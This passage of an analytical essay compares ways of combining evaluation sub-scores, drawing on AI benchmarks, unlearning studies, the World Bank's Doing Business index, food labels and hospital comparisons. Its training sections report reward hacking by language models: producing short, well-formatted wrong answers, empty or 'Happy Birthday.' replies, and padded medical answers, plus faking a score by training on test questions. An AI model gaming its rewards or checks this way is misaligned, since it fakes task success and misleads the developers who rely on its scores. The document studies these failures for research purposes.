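How much a single score leaves out also depends on which systems are being compared. If the standard deviation of the true pass rates were only 0.03, as it might be among a few leading models, the reliability of the 100-question sub-score would fall to 0.26. Readers would then have little reason to trust small differences on a single check, though the total would also be less reliable.

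Park and Kim's sub-score for resistance to pressure is a good candidate for separate reporting. It is based on at least 2,580 answers per model, and its correlation with each of the other six sub-scores is no higher than 0.26. The ranking without it correlates at 0.89 with the full ranking, compared with at least 0.97 when any other check is left out. By contrast, accuracy on single questions correlates at 0.95 with accuracy on several questions asked at once. Haberman's criterion might still support reporting both if the measurements are precise enough, but most readers would learn little from the second.

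### How many abilities are behind the scores

Factor analysis estimates how few underlying abilities could explain a large set of results. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, applied it to 4,395 language models on 19 tests of reasoning and language. In a standard model, a single factor explained 72% of the variation that the tests share, which seems to support using one number.

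Kearns argues that the factor largely reflects the size of the language models, since larger ones do better on almost everything. Another analysis accounted for size and replaced the straight-line relationship between ability and score with an S-shaped curve. The three largest factors then explained 41%, 36% and 14% of the shared variation. The first was strongest on tasks such as counting objects, the second on tasks such as detecting sarcasm, and the third on problems that require tracking several steps.

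However, the explicit adjustment for size doesn't seem to be what broke up the dominant factor. Kearns got almost the same split (41%, 37% and 14%) using the S-shaped curve without that adjustment. The curve stretches differences near the top and bottom of the scale, so the apparent importance of a single ability depends partly on how the analyst expresses the scores. A factor that explains 72% of the shared variation still leaves out the other 28%, along with everything specific to one test.

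Kearns found a clearer effect of model size in the average rank correlation between the tests, which fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when the part of each score that size predicts was removed. A single score therefore describes models of similar size less well than a mixture of small and large ones, but people choosing a model often compare ones of similar size.

### Measuring how well an average represents its parts

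Uzunoğlu, Li and Khashabi (2025), in *The Flaw of Averages*, would keep the average but publish a measure of how representative it is. They divide a benchmark's questions into groups that a model treats similarly, then measure the model's accuracy on each group. Their measure, Harmony, gives group *i* a mass of

*p*<sub>i</sub> ∝ *w*<sub>i</sub> exp(−((*a*<sub>i</sub> − μ)/*b*)²),

where *w*<sub>i</sub> is the group's share of the questions, *a*<sub>i</sub> is the accuracy on it, μ is the overall accuracy and *b* sets how quickly the mass falls with distance from μ. Harmony is the entropy of these masses, rescaled so that 1 means that they are all equal. It is low if a few groups dominate the benchmark or if some groups are far from the average.

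The researchers computed Harmony for 36 models on 19 benchmarks, then removed questions that were very similar to one another. Accuracy stayed fairly stable on benchmarks with high Harmony, such as BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. It often shifted significantly on those with low Harmony, such as PubMedQA, which covers medical research. This is useful evidence, but the researchers deliberately removed more questions from the low-Harmony benchmarks, which could by itself produce larger shifts. They separately examined how the amount of pruning affected the results.

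Harmony also doesn't measure how large the differences between groups are. The value of *b* depends on how spread out the accuracies are, so widening all the gaps in proportion usually leaves Harmony unchanged. For three equally large groups, accuracies of 50%, 60% and 70% give a Harmony of 0.98, and so do accuracies of 20%, 60% and 100%. Uzunoğlu and colleagues intended this, because they wanted to describe the distribution's shape, not its width. But someone worried about a group with 20% accuracy would learn more from the lowest accuracy or the standard deviation.

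### Missing checks

Sometimes a total leaves out a check because there is no result for it. In *VAHBench* (Zhang, Song and colleagues, 2026), AI agents turn a written brief into a short drama series, and automatic tools check the videos for faults. If a tool finds a result invalid, the score for that check is 0. If a check is unavailable, Zhang and colleagues exclude it, average the remaining ones and report separately how much of the evidence was available.

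Under this rule, a system with perfect results on two of three checks and no result on the third scores 1.000, with two-thirds coverage. A second system with results of 1, 1 and 0.9 scores 0.967, with full coverage. Sorting by score would put the first system ahead, although the only known difference between them is that the first has undergone fewer checks. Zhang and colleagues therefore warn against ranking partial results directly against complete ones.

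With any power mean, excluding a check and rescaling the other weights gives the same total as assuming that the missing result equals that same mean of the known ones. This assumption is reasonable if the result is missing by accident and sub-scores tend to rise together. It is much weaker for a check like Park and Kim's resistance to pressure, which the other checks barely predict.

Evaluators could instead publish the range of possible totals by setting the missing result to 0 and then to 1. In the example with two perfect results, the arithmetic mean would be between 0.67 and 1, while the harmonic mean and the minimum could be anywhere from 0 to 1. VAHBench's total includes a geometric mean of four sub-scores, each with a floor of 0.05. If three of them are 0.9 and the fourth is missing, the published rule gives 0.9, but the mean of all four could be anywhere from 0.44 to 0.92.

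Another option is to drop every system with missing results. Kearns excluded 181 of 4,576 models, about 4%, after finding no sign that the missing results were related to size, publication date or overall performance. Little is lost at that rate, but if most systems had missing results, dropping them could leave almost nothing to compare.

Some scores leave out checks that don't apply to the data. Software can estimate a person's pulse from tiny changes in skin colour, but only in a video, so Wei and colleagues omit the pulse check when they score still images. By their formula, the de-identification method WeakenDiff would score 0.42 on still images, but it scores only 0.33 with the video checks included, mainly because it destroys most of the pulse signal. Ranking all 12 methods without the video checks gives the same top three and a correlation of 0.89 with the full ranking. But a hospital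 that wants to monitor patients remotely would still need to know which methods preserve the pulse.

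## When does a single score encourage neglect of one check?

When developers or governments try to raise a composite score, or training algorithms are used to raise it, the aggregation rule affects the sub-scores themselves, which we have treated as fixed so far. Someone who cares only about the total will make whichever improvements add the most to it for the least effort, which can mean leaving a difficult check at zero.

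### The cheapest way to reach a target

Suppose each unit of improvement on check *i* costs *c*<sub>i</sub>, and a developer wants to reach a given power mean M as cheaply as possible. At the cheapest mix, an extra dollar must raise M by the same amount on every check, because otherwise the developer could save money by moving a dollar from one check to another. A small rise in *s*<sub>i</sub> increases M at the rate M<sup>1−p</sup>*s*<sub>i</sub><sup>p−1</sup>/*n*, so *s*<sub>i</sub><sup>p−1</sup>/*c*<sub>i</sub> has to be equal for all checks. Rearranging gives

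*s*<sub>i</sub> ∝ *c*<sub>i</sub><sup>−1/(1−p)</sup>.

Economists call 1/(1 − *p*) the elasticity of substitution. It measures how strongly a buyer shifts from one input to another when their relative prices change, and here it is the same whatever the sub-scores are. The elasticity is 1 for the geometric mean and 1/2 for the harmonic mean, and it approaches 0 for the minimum. For the arithmetic mean it is infinite, so the formula no longer applies, and the developer spends only on the cheapest check until that check reaches 1.

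In this example, two checks both start at 0, the target is 0.5, and raising the checks takes 1 and 9 units of effort per unit of score. In the last column, the effort per unit rises with the score instead of staying constant, and the total effort for each check is *c*<sub>i</sub>*s*<sub>i</sub>².

| Rule | Cheap and expensive check, constant costs | Total cost | Cheap and expensive check, rising costs |
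|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 1.00 and 0.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 and 0.10 |
| Geometric mean | 1.00 and 0.25 | 3.25 | 0.87 and 0.29 |
| Harmonic mean | 1.00 and 0.33 | 4.00 | 0.77 and 0.37 |
| Minimum | 0.50 and 0.50 | 5.00 | 0.50 and 0.50 |

For the geometric mean, the formula would put the easier check at 1.5, but the maximum is 1, so the developer stops there and raises the harder check until the total is reached. If each check takes a constant amount of effort per point, the easiest way for the developer to reach a total of 0.5 is also the worst case for the reader, because it leaves the harder check at the lowest value that total allows: 0 under the arithmetic mean, 0.25 under the geometric mean and 0.33 under the harmonic mean.

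Neglect is less likely when each further point on a check takes more effort than the last, because the first gains on the harder check then take very little effort. The sub-scores are then proportional to *c*<sub>i</sub><sup>−1/(2−p)</sup>, and even the arithmetic mean gives the developer a reason to do some work on both checks. Many real checks probably behave like this, but if a system needs a new design before it can earn its first point, the early gains take the most effort and neglect becomes more likely.

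The choice of mean also matters less once the cheap improvements run out. With a fixed budget of 4, a developer would get sub-scores of 1 and 0.33 under all three means, because raising the cheap check to 1 takes only a quarter of the money. Under the minimum, both sub-scores would be 0.4, which many users would like less. If the target is a combined score of 0.9 instead of 0.5, the expensive check reaches 0.80, 0.81 or 0.82, depending on the mean, and 0.90 under the minimum.

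When costs are constant, changing the weights in a sum has an abrupt effect, because the developer spends first on the check with the highest weight per unit of cost. In the example, doubling or even quintupling the expensive check's weight changes nothing. Once its weight is more than nine times as large, the developer works on it first and neglects the cheap one.

### Rewarding only what can be measured

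In 1991 the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom studied employees with several duties, only some of which the employer can measure. The unmeasured duties have, in effect, a weight of zero. For instance, a school can pay teachers for their pupils' test results, but it can't easily measure whether the teachers encourage curiosity and creative thinking.

In the most extreme version of their model, the employee cares only about the total amount of work. Without a bonus, the employee will do a certain amount and divide it as the employer likes. Any bonus for the measured duty, however small, makes an hour spent on it worth more to the employee than an hour spent on anything else, so the employee spends no time on the unmeasured duty. If the unmeasured duty is essential, the best contract is a fixed wage, even if the employer can measure the other duty perfectly. The employer can also give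 the two duties to different people.

The argument depends on the duties competing for the same effort. If good preparation for tests also made lessons more interesting, a bonus would help both. But when they compete, no mean of the measured results can protect the neglected duty, because that duty isn't measured.

### Eight unlearning methods

The comparison of unlearning methods by Dorna and colleagues partly tests this. They gave each of eight methods 27 tuning trials and kept the settings with the best harmonic mean of forgetting and usefulness. They left privacy out of the tuning because measuring it requires a model that never saw the data to be forgotten, which a developer wouldn't have in practice. The final ranking did include privacy, scored by how closely the unlearned model resembles that reference model under four membership inference tests.

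| Method | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Harmonic mean without privacy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimNPO | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.65 | 0.53 | 0.49 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
| UNDIAL | 0.27 | 0.48 | 0.78 | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.40 |
| AltPO | 0.63 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.55 | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| IdkNLL | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.15 | 0.14 |
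| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.52 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| IdkDPO | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.95 | 0.52 | 0.14 | 0.71 |
| GradDiff | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.59 | 0.009 | 0.87 |
| Model that never saw the data | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.47 |

GradDiff comes second of the eight by arithmetic mean and last by harmonic mean. In the alternative ranking in the appendix, which leaves privacy out, it comes first, while SimNPO drops from first to sixth. That ranking uses a harmonic mean too, so a rule that penalises imbalance did nothing for the check that was missing from it. (The 0.47 in the last row follows from the two sub-scores. The appendix prints 0.58, which is the total with privacy included.)

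Nobody tuned the same methods on all three criteria, so this isn't a controlled experiment. GradDiff might do badly on privacy with any settings. Tuning didn't reward privacy for SimNPO or RMU either, and they did much better on it.

The forgetting score also rewards a model for forgetting too much. The reference model in the last row of the table never saw the data, but it scores only 0.31 for forgetting because it can still guess some of the words in the answers. Scores above 0.31 are not always better, because unusually bad performance on certain facts is a sign that someone deleted them. This is why aggressive methods like GradDiff lose their privacy. The minimum would still rank RMU above the reference model, by 0.47 to 0.31.

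Changing the sub-score would fix this without changing the type of mean. If *f* is a method's forgetting score, an evaluator could use 1 − |*f* − 0.31| / (*f* + 0.31), the same kind of relative difference that the audit of unlearning metrics uses for stability. GradDiff's forgetting score then falls from 0.97 to 0.48, and SimNPO's rises from 0.32 to 0.98. This puts GradDiff last by arithmetic mean as well, at 0.43, and SimNPO first, at 0.87.

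### Doing Business

The World Bank's Doing Business index had a similar problem with a plain average. From 2003 the index rated how easy it was for a typical company to operate in each country. The last edition covered 190 economies and averaged scores on ten topics, such as getting construction permits and enforcing contracts. Governments took the ranking seriously. In 2012 Vladimir Putin ordered that Russia climb from 120th place to 20th by 2018. India rose from 142nd in the edition published in 2014 to 63rd in the one published in 2019, although changes in method make ranks from different years hard to compare.

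Under a plain average, ten points gained by simplifying permits count as much as ten points gained by speeding up the courts. In the last edition, India ranked 27th for construction permits and 163rd for enforcing contracts. The data for India came only from Delhi and Mumbai, so a reform in those two cities was enough to raise the country's score. This doesn't prove that the government neglected the courts to improve its ranking, since courts are hard to speed up in any case and simpler permits are useful.

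There is better evidence of a gap between the indicators and what they were supposed to measure. In 2015, Mary Hallward-Driemeier and Lant Pritchett compared the index with surveys of companies and found that the official times for procedures such as getting a permit had little relation to the times companies reported. A government could therefore improve its score by changing the law, even if officials carried on as before.

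Manipulation inside the Bank was a separate problem. In 2021 the law firm WilmerHale reported that staff had changed China's data on three topics for the 2018 edition under pressure from senior leaders. Kristalina Georgieva, the Bank's chief executive at the time, disputed the findings about her role. The changes raised China's score by less than one point out of 100, but this was enough to move it from 85th to 78th. The Bank's own review had already found irregularities in the 2020 edition's data for Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Azerbaijan. The Bank ended the index in September 2021.

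No aggregation rule could have stopped World Bank staff from altering the Doing Business data, though the overall ranking made the alterations more valuable. In 2013 an independent panel led by Trevor Manuel, a former finance minister of South Africa, had advised the Bank to drop the ranking and keep the indicators, but the Bank kept both. Business Ready, which replaced Doing Business, has no overall ranking.

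### Sums of rewards in training

Reinforcement learning trains a language model by scoring its answers and making high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. Developers often use several rewards at once, such as one for correctness and one for brevity, and usually add them up. A model can learn to earn some rewards in far fewer training steps than others.

In *Uncovering and Mitigating Aggregation-Induced Reward Hacking in Multi-Reward Reinforcement Learning*, Yuan, Fan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on mathematics problems. They used an equal-weight sum of three rewards, for a correct answer, the right format and an acceptable length. Between training steps 35 and 40, the total reward rose from 1.45 to 1.97 out of 3, while the share of correct answers fell from 26% to 9%. The model had learned to write short, well-formatted wrong answers. The table gives averages over three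 sets of test problems, on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Training | Accuracy | Format | Length | Arithmetic mean | Harmonic mean | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.9 | 25.6 | 56.4 | 46.0 | 40.2 | 25.6 |
| Equal-weight sum | 37.5 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 75.4 | 62.7 | 37.5 |
| Changing weights | 60.7 | 70.2 | 69.3 | 66.8 | 66.5 | 60.7 |

The model lost 18 points of accuracy, and all three composite scores still went up. Even the minimum rose, because the untrained model was worse at formatting than the trained one was at mathematics. A developer who considers accuracy essential would have noticed the damage only by looking at accuracy. (The minimum would have worked better as the training reward, since a wrong answer in perfect format would then have earned nothing.)

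In the last row, Yuan and colleagues kept the sum but adjusted its weights during training, giving more weight to rewards that lagged behind, fluctuated or had stopped improving. The arithmetic mean is lower than with fixed weights, but accuracy is higher than before training. Fixed equal weights sometimes help too, raising DeepSeek-Math-7B-Base's accuracy from only 8.5 to 15.9.

Li, Woo and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Reward Hacking*, explain the failure with a simplified model of training. Suppose a language model can either guess briefly or work through the problem. A guess is always short and is correct 10% of the time. A worked solution is correct 91% of the time, but only 10% of worked solutions are both correct and short, and the rest are too long. The expected rewards are:

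| Rule | Brief guess | Worked solution |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of correctness and brevity | 1.10 | 1.01 |
| Minimum of the two | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Gate: brevity counts only if the answer is correct | 0.20 | 1.01 |

The sum favours guessing, even though working through the problem succeeds nine times out of ten. Li and colleagues prove that training in this setting always ends in guessing, whatever the model did at the start. Their proof covers every rule that treats the two rewards alike and gives some credit for earning just one of them. It doesn't cover the minimum, the geometric mean or the harmonic mean, which give no credit here unless the answer earns both rewards. But the minimum doesn't favour worked solutions either, since a correct answer that is too long scores 0. If no answer could be both correct and short, every answer would score 0 and the model would have nothing to learn from.

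### Gates in training

The table suggests treating the rewards differently, which a gate does. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B with a correctness reward and a brevity reward. When they summed the two rewards, the model solved 22% of problems within four attempts. When they used a gate, counting brevity only for correct answers, it solved 58%, and its answers were still 44% shorter than after training on correctness alone. Lowering the weight of the brevity reward only delayed the collapse, and a weight that was safe for one model size failed for another.

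To choose which reward should be the gate, Li and colleagues train the model briefly on each reward alone and pick the one that changes its behaviour least, because they expect an easily exploited reward to change it a lot. This method selected correctness in all their experiments. It is a clever shortcut, but developers usually know which reward they care about most.

*GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026) also tried lower weights before turning to a gate. Its DeepSeek-R1-7B model earned one reward for a correct answer and another for staying under 4,000 tokens. Cutting the weight of the length reward to three-quarters or a half made little difference to how many answers were too long. The number rose clearly only when the weight was cut to a quarter. This looks like the threshold in the cost example, where a new weight has no effect until it outweighs the difference in difficulty.

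Their results on AIME problems also show what a gate costs:

| Training | Algorithm | Correct | Over the length limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| Sum | GRPO | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| Sum | GDPO | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| Gate | GRPO | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| Gate | GDPO | 57.7% | 12.3% |

With either algorithm, the gate improved accuracy but let many more answers run over the limit, so someone who pays per token might prefer the sum. On easier problems from the MATH benchmark, the gate brought no gain, and with GRPO it lowered accuracy from 94.1% to 93.2%.

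The algorithm made a difference too. GRPO, the standard method, compares several answers to the same question by adding up each answer's rewards and then rescaling the totals by their spread. With two answers, totals of 0 and 1 produce the same update as totals of 0 and 2, so meeting a second goal earns no extra credit. GDPO, which Liu and colleagues propose, rescales each reward separately before adding them. Some of the harm that people attribute to sums may therefore come from rescaling the sum afterwards.

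### Checklists as rewards

When no program can verify an answer, developers often have a second model check it against a list of criteria and add up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests this method in medicine, keeping the wording of the criteria the same and changing only how the results are combined. *Coverage* is the score on the kind of detailed criteria that training rewards. *Appropriateness* is the score on separate criteria that doctors wrote and training never used, such as whether an emergency referral is clear.

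| Reward for Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Sum of all criteria | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Sum, with half the maximum length | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Sum, with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Groups of criteria that must all hold | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| One judgement of the whole list | 34.9 | 36.7 |

When the score was the sum, coverage rose by 5.5 points and appropriateness fell by more than half. When told only that a baby had a fever, the trained model wrote more than 10,000 characters and failed both of the doctors' criteria for the case. Two other models compared the answers without seeing any criteria and chose the untrained model's answer in 66% and 94% of pairs.

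The incentive was visible before training. When the researchers edited the untrained model's answers, mentioning one more relevant item without explaining it raised the reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, so an answer with both changes would score well above the original.

Grouping the criteria weakens this incentive. The model earns credit for a group only if it meets every criterion in it, so it gains little from improving on an easy criterion while it usually fails a hard one. Suppose a group has four criteria, and the model meets each of the first three 90% of the time. Raising the probability of meeting the fourth by 0.10 then raises the expected reward by 0.073 of the group's weight, assuming independence. If the model meets one of the first three only 10% of the time, the same improvement adds only 0.008.

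The better rules recovered only about a third of the lost appropriateness, or nearly 40% for the single judgement. The groups' scores are still added together, so a model can still gain by writing more. Merging all the criteria into one group was stricter, but did no better than using a few groups (36.9 against 36.8 when another model had rewritten each group as one description). With one group, all the answers to a question got the same reward in about two-thirds of cases, which gave the model nothing to learn from. Weakening the incentive didn't work either. A penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness only when it was so strong that learning stopped, much like the fixed wage in Holmström and Milgrom's model.

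The sum didn't do damage everywhere, either. Appropriateness rose by 16 points after training with the sum on creative and other writing tasks, though the researchers couldn't fully explain why. On scientific questions, grouping the original criteria helped by at most 3.2 points.

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, combine a weighted sum with a gate to score answers to questions about images. They divide the criteria into essential and additional ones. An answer earns nothing if it fails one essential criterion or only partly meets two, and otherwise earns the weighted sum. Across three sets of training data, their model's average on 15 benchmarks was 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than after training on correct final answers alone. They also changed how the criteria were checked and rescaled, so it isn't clear how much the gate contributed.

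### The lowest score as a reward

Using the lowest of several scores as a reward goes back at least to work on *reward models*, which predict how people would rate an answer. In 2023 Thomas Coste and colleagues trained several such models and rewarded each answer with the lowest of their ratings, so that an answer couldn't earn a high reward by exploiting the errors of just one model. This reduced the exploitation, but Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues soon found that using several models doesn't eliminate it because, as Li and colleagues also note, the models share some errors.

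Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025), in *Stop Summation*, compared the sum with the minimum, although they combined a reward model's ratings of successive steps in a mathematical solution rather than scores on different criteria. With the sum, Qwen2.5-Math-7B learned to write highly rated introductory thoughts without solving the problem. The run collapsed at training step 25, and by step 80 the model's average on five benchmarks had fallen to about 30, from 39.5 before training. With the minimum, one low-rated step gave the whole answer a low score, so adding highly rated steps didn't help, and the average rose to 49.3.

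But at step 270 the model began to exploit the minimum too, answering with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. An empty answer contains no bad steps, and no check tested whether the model had solved the problem. When Cheng and colleagues added a reward for the correct final answer on a tenth of the problems, training was more stable and the average reached 53.3.

### Criteria that no check covers

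The birthday greetings show, in an extreme form, that any rule, whether a sum, a minimum or a gate, can protect only what someone has thought to measure. Wu and colleagues included fluency in their steering benchmark because a model could otherwise score well with incoherent text that kept mentioning the requested concept. For a similar reason, Dorna and colleagues added a gibberish test to their usefulness score. Unlearning often makes a model write nonsense about the material it is supposed to forget, which doesn't reveal that material.

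Developers can't list every criterion in advance, but they can keep some checks out of the score they optimise. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, the medical model's decline showed up on the doctors' criteria because the training reward didn't include them. A check left out of the score loses some of its value once developers use it to choose between models, because they are then optimising for it too.

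Strict rules also increase the reward for faking a result. In Gilda and Gilda's example, a model scores 0.41 for factuality and at least 0.88 on the three other checks. Training the model on the test questions could raise its factuality score to 0.88 without making it more truthful. The composite score would then rise by 0.12 under the arithmetic mean, 0.16 under the geometric mean, 0.21 under the harmonic mean and 0.47 under the minimum.

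Faking an improvement on a check raises the score as much as a real improvement of the same size, so the danger depends on which takes less effort. Faking is likely to be easier when a check is hard to pass, and hard checks often have the lowest scores. Evaluators who use the minimum or a gate should therefore focus most of their auditing on the check that decides the result, ideally with questions the developer hasn't seen.

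## Do readers judge better from a score or from a profile?

Even if nobody has gamed the sub-scores, someone has to draw a conclusion from them. Supporters of the profile assume that readers can weigh several results sensibly, while supporters of a composite score assume that a fixed formula does it better. Psychologists have tested this for decades, mostly by comparing how well formulas and experts predict people's performance at work or university.

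### Formulas against experts

Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, tried to predict how lecturers at the University of Oregon would later rate their graduate students. He took three facts from each application (a test score, undergraduate grades and the selectivity of the student's college), rescaled them to have the same average and spread, and added them with equal weights. The sum correlated at 0.48 with the later ratings, compared with 0.19 for the admissions committee's judgements.

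However, only 23 of the 111 students had usable committee ratings. The 95% confidence interval for the committee's correlation therefore runs from about −0.24 to 0.56, so this comparison can't show on its own that the formula was better. The other studies that Dawes summarises point the same way:

| Prediction | Human judges | Formula imitating the judges | Random weights | Equal weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
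| Neurosis or psychosis, from a personality test | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 |
| Students' grades, judged at Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| The same grades, judged at Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| Lecturers' later ratings at Oregon | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 |
| Value of an ellipse, in an artificial task | 0.84 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.97 |

Researchers imitate a judge by fitting a weighted sum to the judge's own predictions. The imitation predicts more accurately than the judge because it applies the same weights every time, while a person may stress grades for one candidate and test scores for the next. Random weights did about as well as the imitations, provided that each variable counted in the right direction.

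*Mechanical Versus Clinical Data Combination in Selection and Admissions Decisions* (Kuncel, Klieger and colleagues, 2013) pooled 25 samples in which a formula and experts used the same information about candidates. The experts knew the jobs and organisations, and sometimes had information that the formula lacked.

| Outcome | Samples | Experts | Formula | Formula, new candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
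| Job performance | 9 | 0.28 | 0.44 | 0.40 |
| Advancement at work | 5 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.36 |
| Performance in job training | 2 | 0.16 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Grades | 6 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Other academic outcomes | 3 | 0.46 | 0.47 | 0.46 |

Weights fitted to one group usually work a little better for that group than for others, so the last column estimates how well the formula would do with a new group. By that estimate, two of the formula's five advantages disappear, but none reverses. Without the correction, the formula did better in 24 of the 25 samples. The exception was a study of 38 graduate students, in which faculty ratings reached 0.74 and the formula 0.54.

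If scores and outcomes follow a normal distribution, a method whose scores correlate 0.44 with outcomes ranks the better of two random candidates first about 65% of the time, compared with 59% for a correlation of 0.28. For grades, the figures are about 70% and 66%. The gain is worthwhile for an employer who hires hundreds of people, but neither method is reliable for a single pair.

### What the formula does better

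Dawes concludes that people are good at choosing and measuring the right variables but bad at combining them. In one study, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded several features and then rated the overall severity. Their ratings didn't predict how long the patients survived, but a formula using the features they recorded did. This supports collecting careful sub-scores as much as combining them with a formula.

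The exact weights matter little if the variables rise and fall together. Take two sub-scores with the same spread and a correlation of ρ. One evaluator gives the first twice the weight of the second, and another does the opposite. The correlation between their totals is

(4 + 5ρ) / (5 + 4ρ).

The correlation between the two totals is 0.93 if ρ is 0.5, and 0.80 if the sub-scores are unrelated. Dawes warns that the result may not hold for negative correlations. Among the face de-identification methods, privacy and the preservation of visible traits had a rank correlation of −0.87. If ρ were −0.87, the correlation between the totals would be −0.23, so the ranking of the methods would depend mostly on the choice of weights.

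The research also gives little guidance on which formula to use. In the ellipse task, the true value was *ij* + *jk* + *ik*, where *i*, *j* and *k* stand for size, eccentricity and greyness. That rule rewards balance, yet a plain sum had a correlation of 0.97 with it. Even with so high a correlation, the sum can rank an unbalanced item too high, which is what worries supporters of the minimum. An item with values of 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 has a higher sum than one with 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 (1.1 against 1.0), but its true value is much lower (0.19 against 0.33).

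### One grade or several on food labels

Most readers of a composite measure see either the combined score or its components, and aren't trying to judge better than the formula. Shoppers see both formats on food labels. Nutri-Score gives a food one coloured letter, from a green A to a red E, while the Multiple Traffic Lights label marks fat, sugar, salt and other contents separately as green, amber or red.

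*Objective Understanding of Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2018) tested these and three other labels on 12,015 people in 12 countries. Participants ranked three pizzas, three cakes and three breakfast cereals by nutritional quality, first without a label and then with one of the five labels, chosen at random. An answer counted as correct only if all three products were in the expected order.

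With Nutri-Score, the number of correct answers rose by 47% for pizzas, 229% for cakes and 95% for cereals. With traffic lights, it rose by 30%, 143% and 50%. The odds of a larger improvement were 3.07 times as high with Nutri-Score (95% confidence interval 2.75 to 3.43) and 1.77 times as high with traffic lights (1.59 to 1.98) as with Reference Intakes, a label that gives only amounts and percentages.

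A French study of 3,751 people, Egnell, Ducrot and colleagues (2018), *Objective understanding of Nutri-Score Front-Of-Package nutrition label according to individual characteristics*, gives the percentages of correct rankings:

| Food | Nutri-Score | Traffic lights | No label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready meals | 91% | 82% | 34% |
| Sweet biscuits | 91% | 43% | 35% |
| All five categories | 90% | 65% | 39% |

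But a nutrient-scoring formula defined the correct answer. Nutri-Score converts a food's nutrients into points and the points into a letter, so people who saw the letters only had to put them in alphabetical order. The researchers chose products that every label ranked the same way. This makes the comparison with traffic lights fairer but leaves out the foods on which the labels disagree. Someone with high blood pressure might sensibly rank foods by salt alone, and would get no credit if that order differed from the formula's. The experiments therefore show that people can read a formula's result more easily than they can reconstruct it, but not whether that result suits every reader.

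Some of Nutri-Score's advantage may also come from its design. The Health Star Rating gives an overall grade too, but in a single colour, and its odds ratio in the 12-country study was 1.37, lower than that of the traffic lights. Two of the researchers had helped to develop Nutri-Score, so a replication by another team would be useful.

Understanding a label doesn't necessarily change what people buy. In *Objective understanding of the Nutri-score front-of-pack label by European consumers* (Egnell, Talati and colleagues, 2020), 12,391 Europeans chose products as well as ranking them. Nutri-Score again had a large lead in the ranking task, but the labels differed less in their effect on choices. People also don't necessarily prefer the label that helps them most. In *Consumers’ Perceptions of Five Front-of-Package Nutrition Labels* (Talati, Egnell and colleagues, 2019), the traffic lights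 got the most favourable ratings.

### Choosing a hospital

Patients who compare hospitals have a harder task, because they may see a dozen or more measures. Peters, Dieckmann and colleagues (2006) ran three experiments in which 303 adults chose between hospitals and answered questions about the information. Participants understood more and chose better when the display reduced their mental effort and made the meaning of the important information clear. The benefit was largest among people who were less comfortable with numbers. Such a display can still be a profile, since an evaluator can leave out minor measures or explain what a number means without calculating a total.

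A Dutch experiment found much less benefit from shortening the list. Zwijnenberg, Hendriks and colleagues (2012), in *Understanding and using comparative healthcare information*, showed 414 people either 3, 7, 11 or 15 facts about three hospitals that performed hip and knee surgery. The number of facts slightly affected how well people understood the information, but not which hospital they chose.

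This was an easy case for a profile. The researchers had designed one hospital to be the best or equal best on every measure, so nobody had to weigh cleaner records against kinder nurses. The participants were also good readers, and 88% got every literacy question right. The result suggests that a long profile does little harm when one option dominates, but it doesn't show how people handle trade-offs.

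Asking readers which format they want may not show which one helps them judge better. Hibbard, Slovic and Jewett, in *Informing Consumer Decisions in Health Care*, point out that people can use only a limited number of variables but often ask for more. They describe a study in which experts predicted the winners of horse races from 5, 10, 20 and then 40 pieces of information. The experts became more confident as they got more information, but not more accurate.

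### Tools that show several AI scores

There is little direct evidence from AI evaluation. *ExCritique* (Hossain, Mudireddy and Hoque, 2026) tested a tool for examining the explanations that AI models give for their answers to questions about images. The tool shows three scores for each explanation: whether the image supports its claims, whether it favours the chosen answer over the alternatives, and whether it mentions the relevant objects. Sixteen AI researchers and practitioners spent ten minutes with the tool and ten minutes with a spreadsheet containing the same kinds of information.

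They flagged an average of 2.44 possible problems with the tool and 1.69 with the spreadsheet. The confidence interval for the difference is wide (0.04 to 1.47), and nobody independently verified that the problems were real. Both displays were profiles, so the study compares interactive charts with a table and doesn't show whether a profile works better than a composite score.

It does show a use of profiles other than ranking. Some participants looked for explanations with conflicting scores, and several came to doubt the scores. In one example, a model described a cow and a sheep as helping each other when the correct answer was that they were competing. Its explanation got 1.00 for mentioning the relevant objects, 0.33 for support from the image and 0.48 for favouring the chosen answer. A developer who saw only the arithmetic mean, 0.60, wouldn't know that the explanation got its perfect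 score merely for naming the two animals.

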